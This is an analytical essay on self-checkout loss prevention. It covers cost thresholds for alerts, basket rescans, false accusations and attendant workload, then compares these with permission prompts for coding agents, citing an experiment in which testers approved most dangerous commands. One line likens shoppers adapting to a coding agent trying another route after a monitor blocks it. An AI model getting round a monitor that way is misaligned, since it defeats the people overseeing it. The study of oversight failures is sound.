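This is the cost rule with C equal to €0.25 and B equal to the loss minus €0.25. For a missed scan, the break-even precision is 0.25/2.50, or 10%. For a walkaway, it is 0.25/88, or about 0.3%, because recovering one would pay for 352 visits.

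Every group of missed-scan alerts has to meet the break-even figure, so a shop should drop any group that is correct only 3% of the time, even if 30% of alerts are correct overall.

The calculation so far includes the attendant's time but not the customer's annoyance. The next table adds an assumed cost for that annoyance to each false alarm.

| Friction per false alarm | Break-even for a missed scan | Break-even for a walkaway |
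|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.3% |
| €0.50 | 25% | 0.8% |
| €5 | 70% | 6% |
| €20 | 90% | 19% |

Friction quickly becomes the main factor in the threshold. If each false alarm costs €5, a shop should send an attendant after a €2.50 item only when it is fairly sure. The thresholds in the walkaway column are lower, but friction is probably higher there too, because an honest customer will resent being stopped at the exit far more than being asked about a yoghurt. If the attendant reaches only one walkaway in four before the shopper has gone, the 0.3% threshold rises to 1.1%, even without friction.

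A rare event can require strong evidence even when its break-even precision is low. Suppose 2% of transactions contain a missed scan and one in 3,000 ends in a walkaway. With no friction, the likelihood ratio has to exceed about 5 for the missed scan and about 9 for the walkaway. The walkaway needs stronger evidence because its rarity outweighs its higher value.

A list of scanned items with no completed payment is strong evidence of a walkaway, and the till holds that list. Most missed-scan cameras aren't built to catch walkaways, since the shopper may have scanned everything correctly. Some retailers in the 2025 survey had added louder tones and "You haven't paid yet" messages, and some had attendants ask "Would you like a receipt?" That question does unusually little harm if the customer is honest, because it sounds like ordinary politeness.

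### A lower threshold for prompts

According to Hopkins's study, shoppers correct themselves more than 80% of the time when prompted to check or rescan an item. A prompt that takes five seconds of a shopper's time, valued at the same €15 an hour, costs about €0.02. If prompts recover 80% of missed scans worth €2.50 each, a prompt saves €2.00 on average when the suspicion is correct. A prompt is therefore worth showing when the probability of a missed scan is above 0.02/2.00, or 1%, compared with 10% for a staff visit.

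The prompt also changes what the attendant should do next. Suppose the screen shows 100 prompts and half of them are right. Of the 50 shoppers with an unscanned item, 40 scan it and ten don't. The other 50 shoppers have nothing to correct. If every unresolved prompt calls an attendant, the attendant makes 60 visits and finds ten missed scans. Precision drops from 50% for the prompts to 17% for the visits, and the attendant may conclude that the cameras are useless, even though the system has recovered 40 items without the attendant's help.

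At 17%, the visits still save more than they cost, before counting friction. If only 20 of the 100 prompts had been right, four real cases would remain among 84 unresolved prompts, or about 5%, and the visits would lose money. On these figures, the shop should follow up an unresolved prompt only if the original probability of a missed scan was above about 36%. Between 1% and 36%, it should show the prompt without following up.

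However, people who ignore a prompt may be taking more expensive things. If the items still unscanned after the prompt are worth €10 each, the threshold for a follow-up visit drops from 36% to 11%. A shop could check this by recording the value of what attendants recover on these visits.

### What self-correction leaves out

The 80% figure is not a reliable measure of the cameras' accuracy. If it is a share of genuine missed scans, as Kroger's similar figure seems to be, it excludes false alarms. If it is a share of all prompts, it suggests that most prompts are right only if honest shoppers don't rescan items they have already scanned. Some probably do, because the screen tells them to. The shop then charges them twice and records a successful correction.

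A retailer can't calculate the false-alarm rate from even a perfect count of false prompts, because the rate also depends on how many harmless scans the system didn't flag. The 80% figure also leaves out missed scans that never triggered a prompt. To measure both errors, a retailer has to pay people to watch a random sample of video, including transactions the software didn't flag.

A rescan doesn't show that the original error was innocent, either. Someone who meant to steal the coffee also has reason to act surprised and scan it. The shop gets its €2.50 in both cases, so the shopper's intent matters less than it might seem. Hopkins argues that the biggest gains come from making accuracy easier for shoppers, "not from trying to read their intent".

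### How much the interventions save

Missed-scan detection reduced losses by 9% in Hopkins's study, and personal display monitors, which show shoppers live footage of themselves, reduced them by 12%. The second figure is an advance on 2018, when ECR Retail Loss Group found no evidence on whether such displays made any difference. The university's summary doesn't give the number of retailers behind either figure or the comparison used to calculate it. If the two figures are comparable, the displays did at least as well as the detection. They also raised no false alarms, because they don't flag anyone, though every customer has to accept being on screen.

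The share of losses that the cameras detected depends on which losses fell by 9%. If the figure refers to losses from missed scans, and prompts recovered 80% of what the cameras detected, then the cameras detected only about 11% of those losses by value. If it refers to all store losses, detection would be above 50%, because retailers in the 2022 survey attributed only about 20% of unexplained store losses to self-checkout. A buyer should ask a vendor which losses the figure covers before comparing products.

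The study's result for exit gates, which open only for customers who have paid, comes from one retailer. It reported that walkaways fell by 28% and store losses by 30 to 40 basis points over 12 months. The drop in walkaways is too small to explain the drop in losses. A few retailers in the 2025 survey measured walkaways at 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales. With 41% of sales going through self-checkout, cutting walkaways by 28% would save roughly 3 to 8 basis points of store sales. The gates may also have deterred people from leaving with unscanned goods, or the retailer may have changed something else in the same year.

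Any of these savings could shrink as shoppers learn how the checks work, much as a coding agent may try another route after a monitor blocks it. Some retailers in Hopkins's study expect more customers to switch barcodes, try to make payments fail, and stack products to hide them from the camera. Walmart employees had already got past the cameras in 2020 using two of the same item.

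## Basket checks, false accusations and lost customers

Scales and cameras can check each item because the shopper scans everything in one place. Scan-and-go shoppers scan items as they take them off the shelves, using the shop's handheld scanner or an app on their own phone, and most pay at a fixed point at the end. The shop checks a sample of baskets by hand just before payment. An employee either picks out a few items and checks whether the shopper scanned them (a partial rescan) or goes through the whole basket (a full rescan).

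Full rescans find errors far more often than partial rescans. In the 2018 study by ECR Retail Loss Group, five retailers handled 140 million scan-and-go trips in a year and partially rescanned 17 million of the baskets, about one in eight. They found an error in 2.88% of those baskets. One grocer chose about one shopper in 5,000 at random for a full rescan and found an error in 43.4% of nearly 20,000 checks.

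An error can be an item the shopper didn't scan or one they scanned twice. At three retailers with usable records, unscanned items made up 77% of the errors. Many of these omissions look like honest mistakes. At one British grocer, the unscanned items were worth about €2.50 each on average, and shoppers most often missed reusable carrier bags. The biggest loss by value was on 20-packs of Budweiser, possibly because the packaging carried more than one barcode.

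### Why partial rescans find so little

Much of the gap is simple arithmetic. From the full rescans, ECR calculated that a basket of 20 items has a 30% chance of containing an error and a basket of 50 has a 60% chance. Both figures imply an error on about 1.8% of items. If 77% of those errors are unscanned items, about 1.4% of the items in a basket are unscanned. An employee who checks k items at random then finds at least one with probability

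1 − (1 − 0.014)^k.

| Items checked at random | Checks that find an unscanned item |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 25% |

ECR's example of a partial rescan is five items from a trolley of 100. Checking so few items would by itself cut the detection rate from 43.4% to about 7%, a factor of about six. The gap between the two audits is about fifteenfold, so other causes must explain the remaining factor of a little over two, unless staff were really checking only about two items each time. Staff may have picked items that were easy to reach, while anyone hiding something would have put it at the bottom.

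The grocer's customers may also have bought more per trip or scanned less carefully than those at the other retailers, which would have contributed to the gap. However, the way shops choose whom to check should have narrowed it. The grocer picked shoppers at random, while partial rescans usually go to shoppers whom an algorithm or an employee considers risky. If that targeting worked at all, the baskets partially rescanned were worse than average, yet the rescans still found very little.

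The retailers may not have been so different either. Nearly 20,000 checks at a rate of one in 5,000 implies about 100 million trips, so if the grocer was one of the five, it supplied most of the data on both sides. ECR Retail Loss' *Self Checkouts* also reports a similar gap from a later meeting, where Asda, IKEA, Metro and Waitrose discussed their audits of self-checkout and scan-and-go shoppers. Partial checks found errors in 2% to 3% of baskets and full checks in 25% to 50%. An unusual grocer could explain a figure as high as 43%, but it is a poor explanation for a gap that is still about tenfold when the full-check figure is only 25%.

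### How little a pass proves

If the grocer's error rate held at all five retailers, their partial rescans missed about 93% of the faulty baskets they checked. The retailers checked only 12% of trips, so they would have caught fewer than 1% of all trips with an error.

About 42% of the baskets that passed would still have contained an error, compared with 43% of baskets before the check. A pass is therefore almost no evidence that a shopper scanned everything, yet retailers commonly feed a shopper's audit history into the algorithm that selects whom to check next. Someone who has passed three partial rescans may get fewer checks, even though the shop has learned very little about them.

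The same problem affects how retailers judge those algorithms. In the 2022 survey by ECR Retail Loss Group, 64% of retailers with scan-and-go used an algorithm to choose whom to audit, and the 29 that ranked their controls rated it the most effective. But if a retailer trains its algorithm on partial rescans, most of the faulty baskets will be labelled honest in the training data. The algorithm may then become good at predicting which errors staff will notice, and the retailer would see a rising detection rate as success.

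A low detection count can mean that shoppers make few errors or that the check misses most of them. A falling count is just as ambiguous, because rushed or bored staff also report fewer errors. To tell these explanations apart, a shop needs deep audits, which rescan every item in randomly chosen baskets. Random selection makes the sample representative, and the full rescan finds most of the errors a partial one would miss.

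On the partial-rescan figures, ECR Retail Loss Group put net losses at 0.31% of scan-and-go sales, after offsetting items scanned twice. Each 1% of a store's sales going through scan-and-go would then add 0.7 basis points to shrink, less than the 1 basis point estimated for fixed machines. A retailer with only these figures would conclude that scan-and-go was the safer system. On the full-rescan figures, losses were 4.68% of scan-and-go sales, and each 1% of a store's sales going through scan-and-go would add 10.4 basis points to shrink.

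The 4.68% is uncertain. It equals the 0.31% multiplied by the ratio of the two error rates, so it seems to assume that the average faulty basket costs the same in both audits. A comparison of stores with and without scan-and-go gave 5 basis points for each 1% of transactions, but it covered very few stores. The losses are probably well above the partial-rescan estimate, but nobody has measured them precisely.

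Full rescans of just 400 randomly chosen baskets would usually let a shop estimate its error rate to within 5 percentage points. Adrian Beck, who wrote both ECR studies, argues for random audits in an interview with Peacock in *Embracing the Evolution of Scan and Go*, but he says some retailers avoid them because they inconvenience customers. Other retailers give vouchers to the shoppers they check at random. At the meeting with Asda and the others, most of the more than 60 retailers present had little interest in changing their audits much.

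Beck told retailers to decide whether their audits were meant to deter people or to recover goods. A partial rescan may well deter, since a shopper who expects to meet an employee at the end of the trip has a reason to scan carefully. Deterrence could justify a check that finds almost nothing, but to test for it, the retailer would have to vary how often it checks and use full rescans to count whether errors change.

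### Weighing the whole trolley

Grocery Gazette's *Tesco trials giant anti-theft trolley scales* (March 2025) reported a different approach at a Tesco superstore in Gateshead, in north-east England. Customers using Tesco's scan-and-go service, Scan as you Shop, push the whole trolley onto a scale before paying. According to the BBC's *Tesco trials giant trolley scales in Gateshead*, they pay as normal if the weight matches what they have scanned, and an employee rescans the entire trolley if it doesn't. Tesco told The Grocer that the scales would alert customers to items they had missed or scanned incorrectly, shorten queues and reduce the number of staff checks.

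The last aim may be hard to meet. If Tesco's customers made errors as often as shoppers in the full audits did, and the scale detected every one, more than 40% of trolleys would need a full rescan. The five retailers in the 2018 study stopped one shopper in eight, and only for a partial check. Shoppers may scan more carefully if they know their trolley will be weighed. Tesco could also let them look for the unscanned item before it sends staff over.

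A less sensitive scale would stop fewer people but miss light items. Suppose a trolley holds 50 products that each vary in weight as much as the pound of butter in NCR's patent application, which has a standard deviation of about 14 grams. Independent variations partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of 14 × √50, or about 100 grams. To pass 95% of correctly scanned trolleys, the scale has to allow about 200 grams either side of the expected weight. An unscanned 120-gram packet of ham would usually get through.

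Some shoppers compared the scales to border control, though one called them "10x more convenient and faster". Ged Futter, a retail consultant, told the BBC that the service was supposed to be scan and go, but "this is scan and stop while your trolley is weighed." Emmeline Taylor, a criminologist who studies retail crime, said customers would have to take out their handbags and lift children from the trolley seat, and might then queue behind someone the scale had stopped. She warned that "you can lose a customer for life" if they feel wrongly accused. Tesco does not appear to have published results from the trial.

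Taylor's warning also applies to correct alarms. She noted that much scan-and-go loss is accidental, so a scale that correctly detects an unscanned packet of ham can still make an honest customer feel like a thief. A retailer that counts only false alarms will underestimate how many people it offends.

### Do accused shoppers come back?

The best-known evidence on loyalty compares types of checkout rather than measuring the effect of basket checks or false accusations. *Feeling rewarded and entitled to be served* (Nusrat and Huang, 2024) found that customers were more loyal to a store after using a staffed till than after using self-checkout. CNN reported this Drexel University research in *Customers have soured on self-checkout, and a new study says there’s proof*.

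Drexel University's *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* describes the five studies behind this finding. In the first, people answered questions about a recent grocery trip. In the next three, they imagined a trip that ended at one kind of checkout or the other. In the fifth, participants made a real trip but chose their own checkout. The researchers randomly assigned only what participants read beforehand. Those who had read that effort can be rewarding reported similar loyalty whichever checkout they used.

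*Entitled to Be Served* (Nusrat and Huang, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports the size of the effect. Participants rated how willing they would be to return to the store.

| Participants | Imagined purchase | Staffed till | Self-checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 students | 15 items | 5.13 | 4.33 |
| 240 people online | Groceries during the pandemic | 6.01 | 5.73 |
| 423 people online, divided between two basket sizes | 18 items | 5.92 | 5.68 |

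The difference shrank from 0.80 points among the students to about 0.25 in the larger online samples, and the last result fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference was also not significant for participants who imagined buying six items. Participants were also rating imaginary shops, and someone who gives a slightly lower rating may keep shopping at the nearest supermarket for years.

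The experiments compared scanning your own shopping with having a cashier do it. They did not compare shoppers who got a false alert with shoppers who didn't, and the researchers left scan-and-go for future work, so a retailer can't use the results to estimate the cost of a false alarm.

A poll of nearly 400 shoppers seems more relevant but is weaker evidence. *Are self-checkouts causing shopper frustration?* (Gagliordi, 2013) reports that one in three had walked out without their goods because of a bad experience at self-checkout. The poll came from Tensator, a retail technology company that benefits when retailers worry about their checkouts. The question also covered every time a person had ever used a self-checkout. If each respondent had used one 100 times and a third of them had walked out once, shoppers would have abandoned only one visit in 300. The published summary doesn't separate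 false alerts from queues or broken machines, or show whether the shoppers came back.

The closest research is on shop-door alarms set off by security tags. Dawson (1993), in *Consumer Responses to Electronic Article Surveillance Alarms*, surveyed 250 people and found that nearly half had set off such an alarm by accident. He concluded that 16% of consumers might never return to a store where this happened to them. That figure reflects what people expected to do, not what they did. A door alarm is also more public than a message on a checkout screen, and a full rescan in front of a queue is probably somewhere in between.

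How staff handle the alarm may matter a lot. The Retail Bulletin's *Alarm bells are ringing in the High Street* describes a survey, commissioned by a company called TAG, that asked more than 300 shoppers about false alarms from security tags. The alarms embarrassed 57% and angered 8%, while 35% were less bothered and assumed there had been a mistake. In 77% of incidents, staff gave no explanation when they checked the shopper's bags. TAG's service director said that many shops switched off alarms that rang constantly. Some users similarly switch off the checks on a coding agent.

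No published study appears to isolate the effect of a false self-checkout alert on whether a customer comes back. Taylor's warning is plausible, and Dawson's survey gives it some support, but neither provides a number that a shop could use in the cost rule.

### Putting a price on an accusation

The Data Mining Cup, a student data-analysis contest, used a price anyway. In 2019 its organiser, prudsys (2019), gave teams real, anonymised data from a food retailer and asked them to identify scan-and-go fraud without scaring away innocent customers. *Data Mining Cup 2019* (Häni, 2021) reproduces the scoring table, which the organisers said came from empirical observation.

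| | Shopper left items unscanned | Shopper scanned everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop checks the basket** | +€5 | −€25 |
| **Shop lets the shopper go** | −€5 | €0 |

Checking a faulty basket turns a €5 loss into a €5 gain, so the benefit of a correct check, B, is €10. The cost of a false accusation, C, is €25, which cancels out two and a half correct checks. The cost rule therefore gives a threshold of 25/(25 + 10), or about 71%.

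The training data contained 104 faulty baskets among 1,879. Checking nobody would score −€520, while checking everybody would score −€43,855. A model that caught 80% of the faulty baskets would beat checking nobody only if it flagged fewer than about 1.9% of the honest shoppers. Even the 43.4% error rate from the full rescans would not justify checking a random basket, because it is well below the 71% needed.

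The table probably overstates the benefit of checking. If the €5 is the value of the goods, recovering them leaves the shop as well off as it would have been with an honest customer, so a correct check should score zero. Scoring it as a gain is the double counting that Elkan warned about. With a score of zero, B falls to €5 and the threshold rises to 25/30, or 83%. The original +€5 would be right only if catching someone brought a further benefit, such as better scanning on later trips.

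The contest also counted accidental errors as fraud, so the table has no charge for offending someone who made an honest mistake. Suppose a share h of the shoppers with unscanned items are honest, and that a check offends them as much as it offends someone who scanned everything. B then becomes

10 − 25h,

which is zero when h is 40%. Above that, no check pays for itself, however accurate the model. In the 2022 survey by ECR Retail Loss Group, retailers attributed 46% of scan-and-go losses to malicious behaviour, or 56% among the few that had researched it. Either estimate leaves more than 40% of losses to other causes. The honest share of people could be higher still if thieves take more than forgetful shoppers leave unscanned.

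The assumption of equal offence is too strong, since a customer who sees the unscanned ham has less reason to complain. If half of the shoppers with unscanned items are honest and take half as much offence, B is €3.75 and the threshold is 87%. A shop may gain more from making its checks less insulting than from choosing a better threshold.

The €25 cost of a false accusation implies some chance of losing the customer. Suppose a lost customer costs a shop €500 in future profit, and a false accusation does no other harm. The next table keeps B at the contest's €10.

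| Chance that a false accusation loses the customer | Cost per false accusation | Threshold for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | €1 | 9% |
| 1% | €5 | 33% |
| 5% | €25 | 71% |
| 16% | €80 | 89% |

The last row uses Dawson's 16% at face value. With the figures at the top of the table, a shop should check many ordinary baskets, at least before counting staff time, while with those at the bottom it should check almost no one. The existing evidence on lost customers doesn't rule out either policy.

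Retailers that carry out random full rescans already have most of the data they need to settle this. Many scan-and-go services require a loyalty card, so the shop can see what its customers spend afterwards. Because it chose the rescanned shoppers at random, it can compare them with everyone else and attribute any difference in later spending to the check. With 20,000 rescans, even a one-percentage-point rise in the share of customers who stopped coming should be detectable. That comparison would give the average effect of a rescan on all shoppers. To estimate the cost of a false accusation, the shop would also have to look separately at rescanned shoppers whose baskets were correct, and match them with unchecked shoppers who had similar baskets and histories.

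## The attendant who answers the alerts

A shop may never learn that a false accusation drove a customer away, but it sees immediately that an attendant has to walk over and deal with the alert. The earlier calculations priced that visit at €0.25, as if the shop could always buy another minute of an attendant's time. It usually can't in the middle of a busy shift, so every alert, right or wrong, takes up time that other shoppers need too.

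Besides clearing alerts, the attendant is supposed to watch for theft that the machines don't catch. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024), in *Pseudo-Automation*, interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in the United States who had worked with self-checkout. One described thieves who deliberately set off an alert at one machine so that an accomplice can steal at another while the attendant deals with it. A false alarm set off by an honest shopper can likewise cause the attendant to miss a theft at another machine.

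For *Self-Checkout Loss* (2020), Gamman, Thorpe and colleagues watched and interviewed attendants in four European retailers' stores, in a project NCR helped fund. They found that overloaded attendants filter out much of what is going on and respond only to what looks most urgent. One said it was impossible to check on everyone with ten customers at the machines. Ignoring some alerts is a reasonable way to cope, but it adds a second intervention threshold to the machine's. Each attendant sets this second threshold under pressure, and head office probably doesn't know where it is.

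### What 6,000 attendants reported

The largest source on this work is ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022), a survey of 6,170 attendants at nine large retailers in Europe, the United States and Australia. Of these, 59% usually worked alone, and 38% of that group supervised seven or more machines. Asked whether they could monitor all their machines, 25% said no and another 38% said only when the area wasn't busy.

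Among attendants with one to four machines, 47% felt able to cope, compared with 26% of those with nine or more. Having fewer machines helped, but more than half of the attendants with the fewest still struggled at least some of the time. ECR Retail Loss points out that the number of machines is a crude measure of workload because it leaves out how many shoppers use them and how many alerts they raise.

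Weight alerts are a large part of that load. In the survey, 56% of attendants said they occurred many times an hour, compared with 62% for age checks and 59% for security tags that staff have to remove. The law requires the age checks and the shop chose to tag its goods, but a better database or a wider tolerance could reduce the weight alerts. The survey couldn't distinguish genuine weight alerts from false ones, so it doesn't measure their precision.

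About a third of attendants (32%) reported violence or verbal abuse at least weekly. According to their comments, customers lost their temper mainly after a machine fault, after a long wait for help, or when an attendant caught them with something they hadn't paid for. A false alarm can therefore lead to abuse by lengthening the wait, and a correct one by exposing the customer. Attendants with more machines reported more abuse, but the correlation was weak (0.19).

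Attendants in the survey also rated how effective six technologies were, or would be, at controlling losses. They rated weight checks and screens that show shoppers their own faces lowest, although at least 77% considered each of them effective. Retailers' head offices gave nearly the reverse ranking in ECR's other 2022 survey, with weight checks first. Loss-prevention managers see the stolen stock, while attendants deal with customers whose screens have frozen over a correctly scanned loaf of bread. Some attendants asked for more reliable weight checks, so they seem to object more to the false alerts than to the scales.

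The attendants' ranking warrants some caution because Everseen, the camera supplier, helped pay for both surveys, and this ranking suits it better than the managers' did. One retailer also supplied 3,072 of the 6,170 responses, so its machines and staffing levels could have shaped the averages. All the answers are perceptions, so "many times an hour" could mean five alerts or fifty.

### Understaffing and rude customers

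*Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) examines staffing more generally, using a larger American survey by Harvard's Shift Project. The data cover over 14,000 workers at 135 large retail and food companies. In workplaces with self-checkout, 29% of workers said there were always too few staff to get the work done, compared with 23% in workplaces without it. The figures rise to 61% and 52% when workers who answered "often" are included.

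The comparison adjusts for workers' personal characteristics, such as age and education, and for their job tenure, union coverage, pay, schedules and sick leave. The published list of controls doesn't include the type of shop, its size, its number of customers or the local crime rate. Leaving out the type of shop is a serious gap, because 58% of grocery workers reported having self-checkout, compared with only 5% of workers in clothing shops. Part of the difference could come from working in a supermarket rather than a clothing shop.

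Causation could also run the other way, with retailers installing machines where they are already short of staff. One store manager told Moradi and colleagues that they had asked for a third employee and got a self-checkout machine instead.

Workers in places with self-checkout were also 14% more likely to say that customers rarely or never treated them with respect, and 12% more likely to say that customers often or always bullied them. Understaffing probably explains only part of this. In workplaces that were always understaffed, 25% of workers reported frequent bullying, compared with 11% elsewhere. If those figures reflect cause and effect, raising the share of always-understaffed workplaces from 23% to 29% would increase bullying by about 6%, half of the 12% difference that Eom and Schneider found. False alerts might account for some of the rest, but the survey didn't ask about alerts,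 and it covered workers throughout the store, including those who never go near the machines.

### How a queue builds up

Neither survey counted alerts or timed how long shoppers waited, so the effect of extra false alarms has to come from a model. Suppose that alerts arrive at random, that one attendant handles them in turn, and that each takes a minute on average, with some much quicker and others much slower. Let s be the average handling time and ρ the share of the attendant's time that alerts take up. The standard result for this kind of queue is

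average wait = s × ρ/(1 − ρ).

The denominator is the attendant's spare time. Random alerts sometimes come in bunches, and the attendant can only work through a bunch when no new alerts are arriving. Earlier quiet minutes don't help, because the attendant can't clear an alert before it arrives. As spare time shrinks, each bunch takes longer to clear, and the next one often arrives before the attendant has finished.

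The last column of the table shows how much waiting one more alert an hour would add across all shoppers.

| Alerts an hour | Attendant's time taken up | Average wait | Time left for watching | Waiting added by one more alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes | 12 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 hours |

Going from 48 alerts an hour to 54, an increase of one-eighth, more than doubles the wait and halves the time left for watching. At 60 an hour, the attendant never catches up.

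A small rise in the rate of false alarms can add six alerts an hour. Suppose the machines handle 120 baskets of 20 items an hour, and that age checks, security tags and other problems cause 24 alerts. If 1% of items produce a false weight mismatch, that adds another 24, for a total of 48. If the rate rises to 1.25%, perhaps because a few popular products have new packaging, the total reaches 54. If the shop corrects enough of its stored weights to bring the rate down to 0.25%, the total drops to 30 and the average wait falls to a minute.

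These figures also change the cost rule. With shoppers' time still valued at €15 an hour, the three minutes of waiting that an extra alert causes in a quiet shop cost about €0.80. The attendant's visit adds €0.25, for a total of a little over €1, so alerts about a €2.50 item must be right about 41% of the time to break even, compared with 10% when only the visit counts. At 48 alerts an hour, the waiting caused by each extra alert costs about €6.50, so an alert about a €2.50 item isn't worth answering even if it is certain to be right. A retailer might not count its customers' time in full, but at that alert rate it would have to discount their time by about two-thirds for a certain alert to break even.

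This strengthens the case for looser checks at busy times. The cost of a false weight alert depends on how many age checks and faulty barcodes the same attendant is dealing with, so a retailer can't work it out from the scales alone.

The model probably overstates the longest waits. It puts no limit on how many people can wait for the attendant, and at 54 alerts an hour, an average of about eight are waiting. Most attendants who work alone have six machines or fewer. In a real shop, once all the machines had frozen, no new alerts would arise until the attendant freed one, and much of the delay would move to the queue for a machine. The waits would also be half as long if every alert took exactly a minute to handle. A shop can replace these assumptions with its own records, and ECR Retail Loss urges retailers to log how often each type of alert occurs and how long shoppers wait.

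### More attendants or fewer alerts

In the ECR survey, 96% of attendants thought extra staff would be an effective way to deal with losses. The survey report concedes that people usually want more help, but the queue model supports their view. At 54 alerts an hour, a second attendant who shares the work cuts the average wait from nine minutes to about 15 seconds. The two attendants also have a combined 66 minutes an hour to watch shoppers, compared with six minutes for one attendant.

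The wait is longer, about 49 seconds, if each of the two attendants answers only half of the machines, because one can be idle while shoppers wait for the other. Separate sections may still be better for catching theft. An attendant told Gamman and colleagues that two people could see more if each had their own section, and several attendants said they needed better positions more than extra colleagues.

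*From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026) reports that three California cities, Long Beach, Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, now legally require grocery and drug stores to have one employee for every three self-checkout machines. Long Beach also bars stores from giving that employee other tasks that interfere with monitoring, according to CalChamber's *Long Beach Adopts Self-Checkout Staffing Ordinance*. Rhode Island's law, which takes effect in January 2027, instead requires one staffed checkout for every three machines. That gives shoppers an alternative to self-checkout but doesn't guarantee the attendant any help.

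If the 54 alerts came from nine machines, the Californian rule would require three attendants, each handling 18 alerts. Even if each attendant covered a separate section, the average wait would be under half a minute. But the required ratio of attendants to machines is the same however many alerts the machines raise, so a shop can't reduce its number of attendants by fixing its weight database. Some retailers may prefer to close machines. Lanes had been closing in Long Beach by August 2026, according to Donegan's *Monday Morning Coffee* (2026), though chains such as Target and Walmart had already cut back on self-checkout elsewhere, often citing losses and theft.

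### Clearing alerts without looking

Stores can shorten the queue more cheaply by spending less time on each alert. NCR Voyix's *Set your store associates free* advertises a system that lets employees respond to self-checkout alerts on a mobile device from anywhere on the shop floor. Toshiba offers an app that clears some alerts without the employee leaving their station. An employee wearing a VoCoVo headset elsewhere in the store hears the machine's number and the problem, such as an invalid item in the bagging area, and can authorise the transaction by voice.

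If clearing an alert this way takes ten seconds, 54 alerts take up only nine minutes of the hour, and the average wait drops to about two seconds. But an employee who can't see the bag knows only that the weight is wrong, which the machine had already detected. In the earlier example, a weight mismatch meant a 9% chance of an unscanned item. Someone who approves every one of these alerts without checking the bag will be right 91% of the time and will probably never find out about the mistakes.

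At that point the check still delays honest shoppers but has lost most of its benefit, because staff also wave through shoppers with unpaid coffee in their bags. The delay might prompt some of them to scan the coffee, but an on-screen message could do that without an employee. The shop would do better to widen the tolerance, unless the alerts deter people who don't know that staff wave shoppers through.

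Attendants can also clear alerts without looking at them, even when standing next to the machine. Escalation means passing a flagged case to a person for a decision, and escalation fatigue is the decline in that person's attention as alerts, most of them false, accumulate. Attendants who filter out alerts may have escalation fatigue, or they may just be short of time. No retail study covered here distinguishes between these explanations, and the better measurements come from people who approve the actions of coding agents.

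A careless approval can cause further false alarms. Logile's *DIY*, a blog post from a retail software company, explains that when an attendant clears a weight error without correcting the problem, the machine stores the new weight for that item. If the shopper had slipped a jar of coffee into the bag with a scanned packet of ham, the machine might expect every packet of ham to weigh as much as both, and stop the next honest customer who buys one. Mason's design guards against this by waiting for several similar weighings, but counting an attendant's weighing more heavily than a customer's makes sense only if the attendant has checked what is in the bag.

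Remote clearing works better when the employee has other evidence. With the camera from the earlier example, the attendant could visit only when both the scale and the camera flag a problem. The attendant would then respond in person to about 15% of weight alerts, making four or five visits an hour instead of 30. Those visits would still catch 80% of the unscanned items that the scale detects. Only about 2% of the alerts cleared remotely would be genuine.

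To check that figure, the shop would have to have someone look in a random sample of the bags it would otherwise clear remotely. Its ordinary records don't distinguish alerts that an attendant approved without looking from those where the attendant checked and found nothing wrong. A retailer that treats both as false alarms will underestimate the scale's precision and may loosen a check that was working.

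Even attendants who do look often tell the shopper the alert was a mistake. Cashiers told Moradi and colleagues that they blame the machine to avoid accusing anyone, with remarks like "you know how computers are". This spares an honest customer some embarrassment, so stopping people does less harm, but it may also convince shoppers that the alerts are usually wrong. Moradi and colleagues suggest that more accurate machines could make these encounters more hostile, because the attendant would no longer have a believable excuse.

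## Permission prompts in coding agents

A programmer who runs Claude Code in manual mode answers alerts about their own work, whereas checkout attendants answer alerts about other people's shopping. Before the agent runs a command or edits a file, it shows the user the proposed action and waits for approval. According to Anthropic, tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without a prompt. Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when the company began replacing it with an automatic check. Users can still choose manual mode.

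The intervention threshold in manual mode is close to zero. The software checks only whether a command belongs to a type that could do harm, not how likely that command is to do any. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and finds it in almost all safety-related workplaces.

Since almost every command triggers a prompt, the precision of the prompts is the base rate of harm. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a user who gets 100 prompts a day will be asked to approve a harmful command about once every two working weeks. Few harmful commands will run without a prompt, so the miss rate depends almost entirely on whether the user notices them.

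### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the experiment. The testers knew only that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

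Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

That drop, which looks like escalation fatigue, accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, reducing the 910 misses by only 36. Even when fresh, testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. They may have already had a habit of clicking yes, not understood the commands, or seen no reason to care.

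Fatigue may not explain the whole drop either. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Faster testers reach 50 prompts sooner, and they may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic didn't publish how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Someone who approves a command that wipes a disposable test environment might refuse it on a machine that holds their employer's database. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify making its own automatic check the default.

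A more basic gap is that Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have stopped about as many dangerous commands. The experiment is good evidence that these testers let most dangerous commands through, but a poor guide to the exact rate among programmers working on their own projects.

### When people expect a threat

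People catch far more dangerous commands when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 runs, players missed about a third of the threats. They missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine. If Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" commands were similar, its testers missed them at about seven times that rate.

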